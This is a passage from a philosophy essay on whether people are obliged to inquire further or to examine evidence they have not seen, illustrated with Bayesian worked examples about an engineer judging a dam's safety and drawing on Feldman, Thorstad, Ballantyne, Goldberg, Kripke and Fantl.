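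Feldman applied this to the gathering of evidence in *The Ethics of Belief* (2000). He thinks epistemic duties come with the role of being a believer, and that filling that role well means believing in accordance with your evidence. He treats the question of what to investigate as moral or prudential. In a passage that Falbo quotes, he says you should gather more evidence about a proposition only when having a true belief about it makes a moral or prudential difference and the new evidence is likely to improve your chances of being right. Even then, whether you should depends on what else you could do with your time.

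The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* gives an example from Feldman's textbook. A professor is taking his wife to a film that yesterday's newspaper listed for 8:00. He knows that films usually show at the same time each day, so he doesn't check today's paper, which he has in his hand. The film starts at 7:30, and his wife tells him that he wasn't justified in believing it would start at 8:00. Feldman replies that the professor believed what he should have, given the evidence he had on the way there, and that whether he should have opened the paper is a different question.

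This is a plausible account of the professor. Unlike him, Anna has been warned, but an evidentialist would say that adjusting her credence is all she needs to do in response.

### The same disagreement with more or less at stake

Suppose again that the two files are independent and that Anna trusts Ben's reading of his file. Her credence that the dam is safe should then be 0.5.

If the reservoir is empty, nobody lives downstream and the owner has already hired a demolition crew, she can say that she doesn't know whether the dam would have held, without looking into it further. If instead the reservoir is filling and there is a village below the dam, her credence should still be 0.5, because the villagers' presence is not evidence about the embankment. But she may now have a strong reason to read Ben's file.

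The strength of Anna's reason to read the construction file depends on more than the size of the village. If the owner can lower the water within a day with little disruption, she should advise this immediately. Even if she found that Ben had misread the file, her credence would rise only to about 0.94, and a 6 per cent chance of flooding a village is reason enough to lower the water. Nothing she could plausibly find in the file would change her advice, so she has little reason to read it first. Amelia likewise lands at the nearer airport without settling how much fuel she has. But suppose that lowering the reservoir would leave a city without water during a drought. Doing so might then be justified at a credence of 0.5 but not at 0.94, so Anna should read the file that night. High stakes give her a reason to look when what she finds could affect what she or someone else should do.

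### Inquiry with limited time

In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) develops a general account of how people with limited time and ability should inquire. He assesses inquiry by its consequences, as he would any other activity. He explains in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, on The Brains Blog, that the right inquiry is the one that promotes the most value, which he suggests reading as expected value given the person's total evidence. To be rational, the person must also pursue it for the reasons that make it right. On this account, knowledge and understanding can be valuable in themselves, as health and wealth can. Anna might therefore have a good reason to read about a dam that no longer matters to anyone, simply because she would learn something.

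More accurate methods usually take more effort, which people could spend on something else, so a quick method that gives a fairly accurate answer may be the better choice. Thorstad also holds that nobody can be required to use a method beyond their abilities. Simple methods sometimes beat complex ones even when effort isn't a concern, as he notes in The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), because a complex method can fit accidental features of the data too closely. So Anna might do best to spend an hour on the drill logs from the deepest part of the foundation. If the file includes a seismic survey that she can't interpret, she has no obligation to work through it herself, though she may have reason to ask someone who can.

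Thorstad also wants a theory of inquiry to explain why, other things being equal, people should think quickly about unimportant questions and slowly about important ones. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, he adds that the theory should explain why people ought to avoid filling their memories with junk. On this account, looking into a disagreement can be irrational. For example, it would be irrational to count the blades of grass on your lawn because a neighbour disputes your estimate.

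On this view, Anna should stop inquiring when her next hour would do more good elsewhere, a stopping point that the duty to double-check often failed to provide. But the standard may be too demanding. In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which collects responses to the book, Z Quanbeck objects that it seems to forbid most people's ordinary curiosity. Someone who reads celebrity gossip could instead be finding out how to do the most good. Thorstad replies that people can often identify good options even when they can't identify the best one, and that rationality might come in degrees. He also doubts that separate epistemic requirements would make life easier. For example, he could learn more by copying the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth, but he would rather eat a good meal.

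Thorstad agrees with Falbo that inquiry has no distinctively epistemic norms. In *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry* (2022), he calls this position epistemic nihilism for inquiry and notes that it was once the received view. Part of his case is that people often criticise inquiries on practical grounds, as when they say that looking into a conspiracy theory is a waste of time. Alexandra Peláez, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, answers that once someone has unwisely begun investigating a conspiracy theory, we can still assess whether he chooses reliable sources and weighs the counterevidence. Thorstad replies that an activity can have internal standards that aren't epistemic. Someone choosing a breakfast cereal who starts comparing scissors has gone wrong by the standards of her task, but that task is practical.

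Peláez's point is still useful, whatever we call the standards. If Anna investigates whether the dam is safe and ignores a relevant file she could easily read, she has investigated badly. She therefore has a reason to read Ben's file once she starts investigating, but Peláez's point doesn't show that she has to investigate.

Some philosophers think that high stakes affect belief as well as inquiry. Jeremy Shipley, also writing for Syndicate, proposes that only evidence can be a reason to believe something, but practical and moral considerations can help determine how much evidence is enough. Suppose Anna had never met Ben and her credence in "safe" were 0.95. On a view like Shipley's, she might be entitled to believe outright that the dam is safe if it stood above an empty valley, but not if it stood above a village. Thorstad says his theory is compatible with this proposal, though he notes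 that critics think stakes affect only related attitudes, such as accepting a claim for some purpose. The dispute makes little difference to Anna when her credence is 0.5, because she then has no outright belief about whether the dam is safe.

### Protecting a belief by never looking

The hardest case for evidentialism is someone who keeps a belief by avoiding whatever might count against it. Feldman and Conee discuss an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. A headstrong young physicist presents a paper, and a senior colleague raises a devastating objection. The physicist is so obsessed with his success that he doesn't hear it. Kornblith concludes that the physicist's belief in his theory is no longer justified.

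Feldman and Conee reply that this depends on what the physicist noticed. If he knows that a senior colleague is objecting, he has some evidence against his theory, and his belief may no longer be justified. If he is too absorbed in admiring his paper to notice the objection, his evidence hasn't changed, and his belief is as justified as before. He may lack intellectual integrity, but Feldman and Conee consider that a fault in his character and write that "justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions."

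Evidentialism can therefore criticise many people who refuse to examine their opponents' evidence. If Anna knows that Ben thinks the dam is unsafe and leaves his file unread so that she can keep her credence at 0.8, that credence no longer fits her evidence. Most people who ignore the other side of a public dispute are in a similar position, because they know that informed opponents exist. But if Anna had told her colleagues years ago never to pass on a second opinion, and so had never heard of Ben, her 0.8 might fit the evidence she has. Feldman and Conee would then have to call it justified.

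Her fault does not seem to be only one of character. She also fails Flores and Woodard's test of trust, since you would rely less on her judgement about dams if you learned how she avoids second opinions. An evidentialist can agree that she is a poor source and still insist that her belief fits her evidence. Feldman and Conee accept that a thorough rational pursuit of the truth may require gathering evidence responsibly and considering a variety of opinions. They deny only that a belief's justification depends on doing so. This makes their reply more credible, but it also concedes much of what the critic wanted. The remaining question is whether Anna, who has fallen short in pursuing the truth, was obliged to pursue it.

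Falbo can't say that Anna has broken an epistemic norm by not looking. She can say that Anna has wronged the villagers, but that criticism doesn't apply if nobody lives below the dam. Thorstad's theory provides a further criticism without adding an epistemic duty. Perhaps Anna was right not to look for second opinions because her time was better spent elsewhere. She still acted irrationally if she avoided them to protect her opinion, because she wasn't responding to the reasons that made it right not to look. Thorstad assesses inquiry strictly separately from belief, so he can fault how she inquired and leave open whether her credence is justified.

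The evidentialist may not even have to accept that Anna's credence is justified. Anna remembers what she told her colleagues, so she knows she would probably have heard no objections even if there were many. She therefore can't treat their silence as a sign that the dam is sound. If her credence of 0.8 relied partly on that silence, it was too high from the start.

### Where the two views differ in practice

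The two views agree in many disputes that matter. If the answer affects what someone should do and Ben's file is the best check available, Anna should read it on either view. The views differ when she has less reason to care or no opportunity to look.

| Anna's situation | If she has an epistemic duty to check | If checking is a practical matter |
|---|---|---|
| She stays at 0.8 and ignores Ben | She is epistemically at fault for not checking and for keeping her credence | She is epistemically at fault only for keeping her credence |
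| She moves to 0.5, and nothing depends on the dam | She still ought to check, unless something more important prevents it | She may leave the question there |
| She must advise the owner before she has time to check | She has a duty that she can't fulfil in time | She has no epistemic duty to check |

The views also differ on what she may think in the meantime. Palmira's later book, *The rational inquirer* (2025), combines the duty to double-check with permission to keep your original conclusion as a hypothesis that guides further inquiry. Thomas doesn't need a hypothesis about the dog, because he isn't going to investigate.

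Neither Falbo nor Palmira has an epistemic objection to Anna in the case where she arranged never to hear of Ben, so long as her credence fits her evidence. Palmira's duty begins only when someone receives evidence that she may have misjudged the question, and Anna has made sure that she won't receive such evidence. We could criticise her on epistemic grounds for not looking only if an epistemic norm applied before any opponent appeared, as Flores and Woodard think some do.

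The difference matters most for people with opinions on public questions that they will never have to decide. Under the practical view, they often don't have to read their opponents' evidence, but if they don't, they must hold their opinions with less confidence. They could try to keep their confidence by combining Falbo's view of inquiry with Kelly's steadfast view of belief. That might work when both sides have the same evidence, but it wouldn't help Anna, because Kelly also thinks that she should give considerable weight to Ben's opinion while she lacks the evidence behind it.

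## The view that unseen evidence already weakens your belief

Kelly thinks Anna should give weight to Ben's opinion of the construction file. Some philosophers hold that a file she hasn't read can count against her own opinion even before she hears what anyone thinks of it. They call this *unpossessed evidence*, which is evidence you know or should know exists but haven't examined. On this view, Anna may leave the file unread, but she must then be less confident in her belief than before.

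### From an unread shelf to a doubtful sample

Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits* (2019) develops arguments from his 2015 article, "The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence". In one example, Sammy read a dozen articles and a couple of books on free will in graduate school, and concluded that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Years later she walks past a library shelf and sees several dozen books on the question that she has never read, some of which argue against her view. In another example, Holden, who once thought hard about government spending and economic growth, searches for the topic online after fifteen years of work and family and finds thousands of results. His old reasoning still seems right to him when he goes over it. Ballantyne thinks that both now have reason to be less sure of their conclusions.

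His argument turns on how they came by the evidence they do have. He calls a sample of evidence fair if the process that produced it gave every possible sample of that size the same chance of selection. A sample is representative if it makes reasonable the same type of attitude, such as belief or suspended judgement, that the whole body of evidence would. In outline, Sammy's case runs:

1. She has read only a small part of the evidence on free will.
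2. Her teachers and her own tastes largely decided which part, so she has reason to deny that her sample is fair, or at least to suspend judgement about it.
3. If she doubts that her sample is fair, she has reason to doubt that it is representative, and so to doubt that it supports what it seems to support.
4. Unless she can answer this doubt, she can't reasonably go on believing as she did.

Philosophers call anything that removes a belief's justification a *defeater*. The doubt in step 3 is an undermining defeater, because it is a reason to doubt Sammy's grounds but leaves open whether her conclusion is true. A drill log showing a cracked foundation would be a rebutting defeater for Anna, because it would be evidence that the dam is unsafe.

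Step 3 requires the wrong kind of sample. If Anna drew fifty pages at random from everything ever written about the dam, most would be invoices. She would learn more from fifty pages picked by two engineers, one who trusted the dam and one who didn't. That sample would be thoroughly unfair in Ballantyne's sense, so an unfair sample is not always worse. Sammy has a better reason to worry if whatever determined her reading also made it likely to favour one answer, as would happen if her teacher set the reading list and shared the view she ended up with.

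The 2015 article also contained a simpler argument, which the book leaves out, that if you have very likely missed a defeater for your belief, you already have a reason to doubt that belief. This is hard to deny, but the size of an unread literature does not show that it contains a defeater. To show that, you would need some idea of what is in it.

### Whether the unread file might as well support you

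For all Sammy knows, the books on the shelf would strengthen her view. Anna's numbers show how much force this objection has. Suppose that she has not met Ben and knows only that a construction file exists, that it is independent of hers, and that such files point the right way four times in five. As before, two such files agree with probability 0.68, which would take her credence to about 0.94, and conflict with probability 0.32, which would take it to 0.5. The average of the two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is

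(0.68 × 0.94) + (0.32 × 0.5) ≈ 0.8

which is where she started. This holds whatever the numbers are. Anyone who follows Bayes's rule and expects, on average, to be less confident after reading something should be less confident already.

The mere existence of the file therefore gives Anna no reason to move from 0.8. It does show that her credence is fragile, since there is almost one chance in three that reading the file would lower it to 0.5. If anything depends on the answer, she has a reason to read it. The objection therefore removes much of the bearing that unseen evidence has on what to believe, but not its bearing on whether to inquire further.

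Ballantyne can reply that the calculation assumes Anna's own file favours "safe" 4 to 1, which is the figure his argument attacks. Suppose she comes to think there is an even chance that somebody removed every worrying reading from the monitoring file before it reached her. A file with those readings removed would look reassuring whether or not the dam was safe. The probability that she would see a reassuring file is then 0.9 if the dam is safe and 0.6 if it isn't. Her evidence now favours "safe" only 3 to 2, so her credence should be 0.6, even though she has learned nothing about the construction file.

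Such a doubt can only move her back towards the even odds she started with, provided that people are no more likely to tamper with the records of unsafe dams than of safe ones. To think the dam more likely unsafe than safe, she needs some indication that the unseen evidence supports that conclusion.

### When an opponent's dissent gives the direction

Ben supplies that indication. Suppose, as before, that he misreads a file one time in ten. He will then say "unsafe" with probability 0.74 if the dam is unsafe and 0.26 if it is safe, so his saying it multiplies Anna's odds by 0.26/0.74:

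4 × 0.26/0.74 ≈ 1.4

Her credence should fall from 0.8 to about 0.58, even though she hasn't opened his file. If he misread half the files he saw, his opinion would give her no evidence and she could stay at 0.8.

The argument applies even if Ben isn't Anna's peer. He may be a somewhat worse engineer, as long as his judgments about the material she hasn't seen are more accurate than chance. King's point that true peers are very rare therefore doesn't answer the argument, because many people have read something you haven't and are fairly good at judging it.

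How much Anna can learn from a dissent also depends on who else has read the evidence. Suppose ten engineers have read the construction file, each would have come to her if it had worried them, and only Ben did. If each independently misreads a file one time in ten, she should expect about one false alarm from a file that supports the dam's safety. Ben's warning, together with the silence of the other nine, should therefore make her more confident. If the other nine had never read the file, or had reasons to keep quiet, the same warning could instead make her less confident.

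### Whether the argument spreads to nearly everything

Hardly anyone who believes that smoking causes lung cancer has read more than a small part of the research, and nobody chose that part as a fair sample. If the argument works against Sammy, it seems to work against them too. According to Fantl's (2020) review of *Knowing Our Limits*, another chapter of Ballantyne's book extends the argument to objections that nobody has made but easily could have. It is often an accident of history that no critic has yet produced a devastating objection to something you believe, and Ballantyne thinks this is also a reason to be less confident.

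His main targets, however, are controversial beliefs, and step 4 lets him exempt the others. People who have read the research on smoking agree about what it supports, and their agreement resolves any doubt about your own small sample. Sammy can't rely on such agreement, because specialists on free will disagree. This keeps the argument from extending to uncontroversial beliefs, but it also makes the unread books much less important in themselves. Sammy is in a worse position than someone with an ordinary belief about smoking because informed people who have read those books reject her view.

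Once Sammy has lowered her confidence because she has read so little, she doesn't have to lower it again for the same reason. She may notice that she has still read very little, but she has already allowed for that.

Fantl thinks that many controversial beliefs can survive as well. He distinguishes two ways of answering an objection. A targeted answer shows exactly where the objection goes wrong. You have a holistic answer when you can't find the mistake but your total evidence makes it reasonable to think there is one. For example, someone shown a clever "proof" that 2 equals 1 can go on believing that it doesn't, even if she never spots the division by zero. Fantl agrees that we often lack targeted answers to the evidence we haven't read, but he doubts that Ballantyne has shown we lack holistic ones. He also notes that Ballantyne relies on something similar himself. In response to the objection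 that his method undermines his own controversial theory, Ballantyne lists six replies and argues that it is more plausible that at least one of them is right than that the objection succeeds.

How well a holistic answer works depends on how strong the original evidence was. At odds of 10,000 to 1, an opposing file worth 4 to 1 still leaves you at 2,500 to 1, and you can reasonably ignore it. Anna's odds are only 4 to 1, so the same file leaves her with no opinion. Fantl's examples of beliefs that might survive include human-caused climate change and the existence (or non-existence) of God. A non-specialist's total evidence about climate change includes the agreement of the people who study it. Believers and atheists have no such agreement to rely on, and their total evidence includes the fact that well-read people have reached the opposite conclusion.

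### Evidence that your job requires you to have

Ballantyne's argument doesn't apply to people who have no idea that there is anything left to read. Suppose Anna certifies dams, and her profession's rules require her to read the construction file. She never asks for it because she forgets that such files exist. She has not met Ben. Nothing she is aware of counts against her 0.8, but the villagers could fairly complain that she should have known about the foundation.

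Goldberg (2017) sets out in *Should have known* when a complaint like this is true. You should have known something if you don't know it and other people have, or would have, legitimate expectations about your knowledge that you could meet only by knowing it. He regards this much as uncontroversial. He spends most of his effort defending the claim that the complaint can be true of people whose evidence at the time put them in no position to know.

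Goldberg finds two main sources for these expectations. One is taking part in a legitimate social practice, whose standards entitle others to expect certain things of you because of your role. A patient is entitled to expect her doctor to know about a dangerous side effect. This is more than a prediction, since she is entitled to expect it even if she suspects that the doctor never reads the journals. By contrast, Goldberg notes that the rules of football don't entitle anyone to expect footballers to run fast, though most do. The other source is the moral and epistemic expectations that people have of one another generally, such as that you will notice other people's feelings.

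Evidence that you should have had can remove your justification even though you never had it, which philosophers call *normative defeat*. Anna's confidence of 0.8 fits the monitoring file, but it would have been 0.5 if she had also read the construction file. On this account, her confidence is already unjustified, even though she hasn't read that file. If the file had supported her belief, the belief would have remained undefeated, although she would still have neglected her job.

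Most of the detailed expectations about what evidence a person should have come from professional roles, so normative defeat affects experts more than the public. No one is entitled to expect a householder below the dam to have read drill logs. If he believes what a certified engineer told him, the logs count against the engineer's belief but not his.

Ballantyne's argument, by contrast, applies most strongly to people who have read least. It depends on what evidence you think exists, so a householder who learns of a thick file that nobody has shown him may have a reason for doubt, while a certifier who has forgotten that such files exist has none. Goldberg's argument depends on what others are entitled to expect of you, and you can fall short of that without any sign that something is wrong. The two arguments may also give different results when a person has been careful but unlucky. Goldberg's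 *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) considers people whose higher-order evidence misleads them about evidence they should have had. If the records office wrongly tells Anna that no construction file survives, she has less reason to worry about one, but the rules of her profession may still require her to look elsewhere.

The two accounts also differ on whether it is enough for Anna to lower her credence. That would answer Ballantyne's doubt, but the villagers would still have a complaint, because they expected her to know whether the dam was safe. Goldberg's account comes closer to a duty to look, but it bases that duty on her role and gives no similar reason to someone who merely has an opinion about dams.

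### Can ignorance defeat a belief?

Ballantyne can easily answer the complaint that what you don't know can't affect what you are justified in believing. Sammy knows that the books are there and that she hasn't read them, and on his view this knowledge is what weakens her belief. An evidentialist can accept this account.

Goldberg can't answer in this way, because the evidence he has in mind may be unknown to the believer. His dispute with evidentialists is over careless inquiry, which *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* treats as the source of the most powerful objections to their view. Some of Goldberg's allies have tried to settle the matter with thought experiments that the philosopher Gilbert Harman published in 1973. Suppose that the dam is safe and Anna has good grounds for thinking so, but a forged log in the construction file has convinced everyone else in the office that it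 is unsafe. Many people feel that Anna doesn't know the dam is safe, since she is right only because she missed what everyone else has seen. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, points out that Harman regarded his own examples as Gettier cases, in which a person has a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge. The examples suggest only that unseen evidence can deprive you of knowledge, so anyone who thinks it can also deprive you of justification must argue for that separately.

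In *Normative Expectations in Epistemology*, Goldberg argues separately that people constantly hold one another to such expectations, so explaining them away has more serious drawbacks than many philosophers appreciate. He prefers normative defeat to the alternatives but doesn't claim to have vindicated it. That caution seems right, because an evidentialist can still reply, as to Flores and Woodard, that the villagers blame Anna only as an engineer.

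Goldberg allows that a person should have known something she had no reasonable way of finding out, which seems to break the rule that "ought" implies "can". He replies that this "should" reflects what others may rightly expect of her, and that there is no clear reason to apply the rule to expectations. He also separates it from blame, so Anna may fall short through no fault of her own. Simion, in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, objects that basing those expectations on social roles lets bad social norms affect what people are justified in believing. If certifiers by custom never questioned a famous builder's work, nobody in the trade would expect Anna to read his files. Goldberg requires the practice to be legitimate, which may exclude this custom, but he then needs a standard of legitimacy that doesn't come from the practice.

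### Experts outside their own field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) examines one way experts go wrong about unseen evidence. Epistemic trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgement on questions in another where they lack competence. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

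On Ballantyne's account, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser may lack either or both. Trespassing is common because many questions are what he calls hybridized, meaning that answering them takes evidence or techniques from more than one field. What killed off the dinosaurs is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. The safety of an old dam depends partly on water pressure and partly on rock. If Anna knows only about water, she will still have trouble interpreting the drill logs once she has access to them.

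Ballantyne doesn't think unseen evidence always matters. A mechanic who has run a reliable five-minute test on an engine may ignore a second test that takes several hours, even though he doesn't know what it would show. But someone who realises that her question is hybridized has reason to think her own field's methods are not enough to answer it, so she should be less confident unless she has a good defence.

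He considers three defences and thinks that few trespassers can use them. An expert might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or nothing that would count against her. That is a fair defence against astrology, but outsiders are poor judges of whether a field is worthless, and the evidence in interdisciplinary debates usually points in several directions. She might say that her own evidence settles the question, but then she has to explain why informed people still disagree about it. Or she might say that her skills carry over, but even if they do, she still hasn't seen the other field's evidence, and psychologists have found that skills often don't carry over. In one study, Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. In another, historians interpreted documents about a battle of the American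 Revolution better than school pupils did, but specialists in American history did better than other historians.

Ballantyne recommends that experts who trespass on a second field either master it or stop giving confident answers to questions that depend on it. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, for example, the philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of their work to judge what it showed. An expert who can't master the other field can ask a colleague from it to test her answer, though she then has to find out whether the colleague is typical of the field. Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question outside your field, which can be appropriate, from holding a confident opinion about it.

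In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that these don't justify trespassing unless outsiders also have a sense of how, and to whom, to defer. By deference they mean taking the opinions of others and the shape of their debates very seriously. If Anna taught herself to read drill logs over a weekend, she might understand every entry and still not know which of her worries geologists had dealt with long ago.

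## The view that you may refuse to look

If Anna would only misread the drill logs, perhaps she should not read them. An evidentialist would accept this if she lowered her credence to account for Ben's opinion. A bolder view is that people may sometimes refuse to examine the evidence against a belief and stay just as confident, because they know that the evidence would mislead them.

### The dogmatism paradox

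The philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument in a lecture, which Gilbert Harman first discussed in print in 1973, that seems to permit this for everything a person knows. Suppose that Anna doesn't merely think it likely that the dam is safe, but knows it. Then:

1. Anna knows that the dam is safe.
2. If the dam is safe, any evidence that it is unsafe is misleading, because it points to something false.
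3. So Anna knows that any evidence that the dam is unsafe is misleading.
4. She should disregard evidence that she knows to be misleading.
5. So she may resolve now to disregard any evidence against the dam that she comes across later.

The third step assumes that when people know something, they also know whatever they can see follows from it. None of the steps looks outrageous, but the conclusion does, because it would let anyone who had ever known something ignore everything they heard about it afterwards.

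Harman answers that getting new evidence can change what you know. If a survey crew finds a crack through the foundation tomorrow, Anna may no longer know that the dam is safe, and then she won't know that the crew's report is misleading either. So knowing today that the dam is safe doesn't entitle her to ignore the report when it arrives.

Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, adds an objection about the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree about a hypothesis. A dogmatist who first visits the one who supports it comes to believe it and then dismisses the other as misleading. If he had started with the other, perhaps because that office was closer to his home, he would have ended up with the opposite belief on the same evidence. Kelly thinks the order can't make that difference to what it is reasonable to believe.

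Both replies concern evidence that someone already has, so they don't rule out Anna avoiding evidence she hasn't seen. Harman's answer even seems to give her a reason to avoid it, since reading it might destroy her knowledge. Kelly quotes a story in which a friend begged the American philosopher C. S. Peirce not to read a certain newspaper. The friend said its fallacies might convert Peirce, who was no economist, from free trade to protection. The friend added that Peirce admitted free trade was the true doctrine and didn't want to believe something false.

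Anna's risk of being misled by the file depends on how well she weighs evidence. Suppose her credence that the dam is safe is 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. To bring her to even odds, the evidence would have to be 99 times more likely if the dam is unsafe than if it is safe. If the dam is safe, her chance of meeting evidence at least that strong against it is at most about 1 in 100. So if she weighs evidence correctly, she is unlikely to lose a well-supported belief that is true, and she gains some protection in case it is false. To justify leaving the file closed, she would have to say either that her knowledge lets her ignore the remaining 1 per cent chance that the dam is unsafe or that she can't trust herself to read the file properly.

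### Whether your opponent could say the same

Ben could go through Kripke's five steps with "unsafe" in place of "safe". That suggests testing any reason not to look by asking whether an equally confident opponent could give the same reason. If so, both could refuse to look, at least one of them would be protecting a false belief, and neither could tell from the reason which one.

The dogmatist's argument fails this test. Its first premise is true of at most one of the two engineers, but both would assert it. The argument fails in the same way in Kelly's example of the two authorities, where one person would have used it to defend the opposite belief if he had turned left instead of right on leaving his house. Members of groups that teach distrust of outsiders can use the argument as easily as anyone else.

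An argument can fail the test and still be sound when the right person uses it. If Anna knows that the dam is safe, all her premises might be true while Ben's first premise is false. Failing the test shows only that she can't use the argument to work out whether she knows this, or to persuade anyone else that she does.

### Fantl's case for a closed mind

Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) defends the dogmatist's conclusion, but only for certain cases. Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" to you if you have spent significant time on it, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. Fantl counts you as open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to become less confident in your view if you find the argument apparently flawless. So studying an argument isn't enough to make you open-minded towards it. Someone could spend her life studying Zeno's arguments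 that nothing moves and still be closed-minded towards them, because she would never take seriously the possibility that they are right.

Fantl (2024) gives the main argument in three steps in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*. First, you can know that a controversial claim is true even when you face an apparently flawless argument against it. Second, when you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. For example, if you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it. Third, if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to let it change your mind. So if you know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing Kennedy, you shouldn't be open-minded towards arguments that he was under orders.

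To support the first step, Fantl imagines a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He can't explain the fingerprints, but he still knows that he did it. This case is easy because he has a memory that nobody else has. Fantl thinks the same can be true of public controversies in which the two sides could share all their evidence. Clever people have worked hard to produce convincing arguments on each side, so a non-specialist should expect to meet some that he can't fault. If he knew something while expecting this, he will often still know it after it happens. Fantl's examples include the beliefs that vaccines don't cause autism and that the Holocaust occurred.

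The second step is more doubtful. Nobody gains anything by drinking petrol, but people often sensibly guard against things they would say they know won't happen, as when they insure a house. Reading a contrary report can be a similar precaution. If an engineer knew that a dam above a village was safe and received a report that it wasn't, the villagers would want her to read it. Fantl says he doesn't defend this step much and takes it from other work on how knowledge relates to action. Some philosophers in that debate would reply that with a village at risk, the engineer doesn't know the dam is safe unless her evidence is stronger than usual. That would save the principle, but it would also make ignoring evidence harder to justify the more the evidence matters.

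You can refuse to be open-minded towards an argument and still look at it. Fantl accepts that you should sometimes engage with an argument you know to be misleading, for example when its error is easy to correct or to stand by people it demeans. But he thinks that in many ordinary situations you can't do this well. If you pretend to be persuadable, you deceive the other person, and if you admit that nothing they say will move you, you will probably offend them and achieve nothing. McCormick replies that when false and harmful beliefs are spreading, we have good reason to try to change at least some believers' minds, and that we can do so without objectionable deception. Fantl agrees this is probably possible but thinks it takes unusual charm. Their dispute is about how to treat people in conversation, so it gives Anna no reason to avoid reading Ben's file alone.

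Someone who argues in public may be less free to refuse to look. Fantl discusses the argument theorist Ralph Johnson, who holds that anyone who tries to persuade people rationally takes on a commitment to answer their objections, including implausible ones. Johnson applies this even to Martin Luther King, who wrote that he seldom replied to critics because his secretaries would have had time for little else. Fantl rejects the view as a general rule. Even if Johnson is right, the commitment would not bind a person who keeps her opinion to herself.

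### How inexperience can protect a belief

Whether knowledge survives an apparently flawless argument depends, for Fantl, on how surprising it would be for you to miss the flaw. He uses Bayes's rule:

P(misleading, given that you find no flaw) = P(misleading) × P(you find no flaw, given that it is misleading) / P(you find no flaw)

Suppose that several inspectors have told a householder below the dam that it is safe, and he is 95 per cent confident that they are right. He then reads a statistical argument that it is unsafe. He knows little about statistics, so he would find no flaw in 80 per cent of misleading arguments of this kind and in 90 per cent of those with true conclusions. The overall chance that he finds no flaw is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.805. After finding none, he should have a credence of

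0.95 × 0.8 / 0.805 ≈ 0.94

that the argument is misleading and the dam safe. A statistician who began with the same confidence, but who would miss the flaw in only 5 per cent of misleading arguments, should fall to about 0.51. The argument should barely affect the householder because he is so poor a judge of it.

Fantl sets several conditions on keeping your knowledge in this way. You must already have the knowledge, and your support must be well above the threshold for it, so that a small loss doesn't take you below. Your knowledge must rest on something you are competent to judge, as the householder may be competent to judge whether his inspectors are honest and qualified. The opposing argument must depend on kinds of evidence or methods you can't reliably evaluate. And you must not dismiss the argument out of prejudice or a wish to protect yourself.

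It must also be unsurprising that such an argument exists. Fantl considers a patient whose surgeon has diagnosed a broken wrist bone. While waiting for a second opinion, the patient sees his X-ray on the company doctor's desk with the note "No visible fracture". He can't read X-rays, but he no longer knows that the bone is broken, because X-rays of broken bones don't usually come with notes like that. By contrast, he would expect to find persuasive arguments on both sides of a long-running public controversy.

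Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes knowledge easier to keep. As Fantl describes the objection, an amateur should reason that an expert who found the argument flawless would have to become less confident, and that he should too. Fantl replies that the amateur can presume an expert would find the flaw, but concedes that he may lose his knowledge if he learns that an expert has tried and failed. The calculation supports Fantl here, but it also suggests that the householder could ask whether any statistician has answered the argument, which he can do without learning statistics.

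### When reading makes a beginner worse off

Peirce's friend worried that Peirce would give up a true belief merely because he couldn't refute a newspaper. The same numbers show how serious that worry can be. Suppose 100 householders each face a different argument of this kind, and all change their minds whenever they can't find a flaw. In 95 cases the original belief is true, and the arguments mislead 76 of those householders while the other 19 find the flaw. In the remaining 5 cases the belief is false, and the arguments correct it in 4 or 5. The number of householders who are right falls from 95 to about 24. They would do much better not to read, particularly if somebody had chosen the evidence for its power to persuade.

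But this result depends on how many of them were right to begin with. If only 50 of the 100 had started with a true belief, 10 of those 50 would see through the misleading arguments, and 45 of the other 50 would learn that they were wrong. Reading would then raise the number who are right from 50 to 55. The readers are equally incompetent in both cases, and refusal is so attractive in the first because their original belief came from a good source.

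Peirce's friend took that for granted when he assumed that free trade was the true doctrine. A protectionist's friend could have used the same words to warn him against reading free-trade papers, and each friend might have been right that the man he was advising couldn't judge economic arguments. But if Peirce couldn't judge them, he couldn't rely on the ones that had persuaded him of free trade either. So inexperience gives people on both sides a reason not to study the technical case, but it doesn't give them a reason to stay confident. They need support for their confidence from a source they can assess. The householder has such support if his inspectors agree, but a neighbour who rejects what all the inspectors say does not.

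Fantl looks for other differences that would let you dismiss your opponent's argument and keep your own, and he applies much the same test himself. One candidate is what he calls the "here-we-go-again" induction, which lets you discount a new argument if earlier arguments with similar content proved misleading. Supporters of same-sex marriage have used it, pointing out that opponents of interracial marriage also appealed to the welfare of children. Opponents of abortion use it too when they point out that defenders of slavery also denied that some human beings counted as fully human. Fantl accepts the first argument but not the second. He notes that the same reasoning seems to threaten modern science, since many past scientific arguments looked flawless and turned out to be misleading. He hopes that some restricted version will work, but he doesn't rely on it.

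### Checking whether you know

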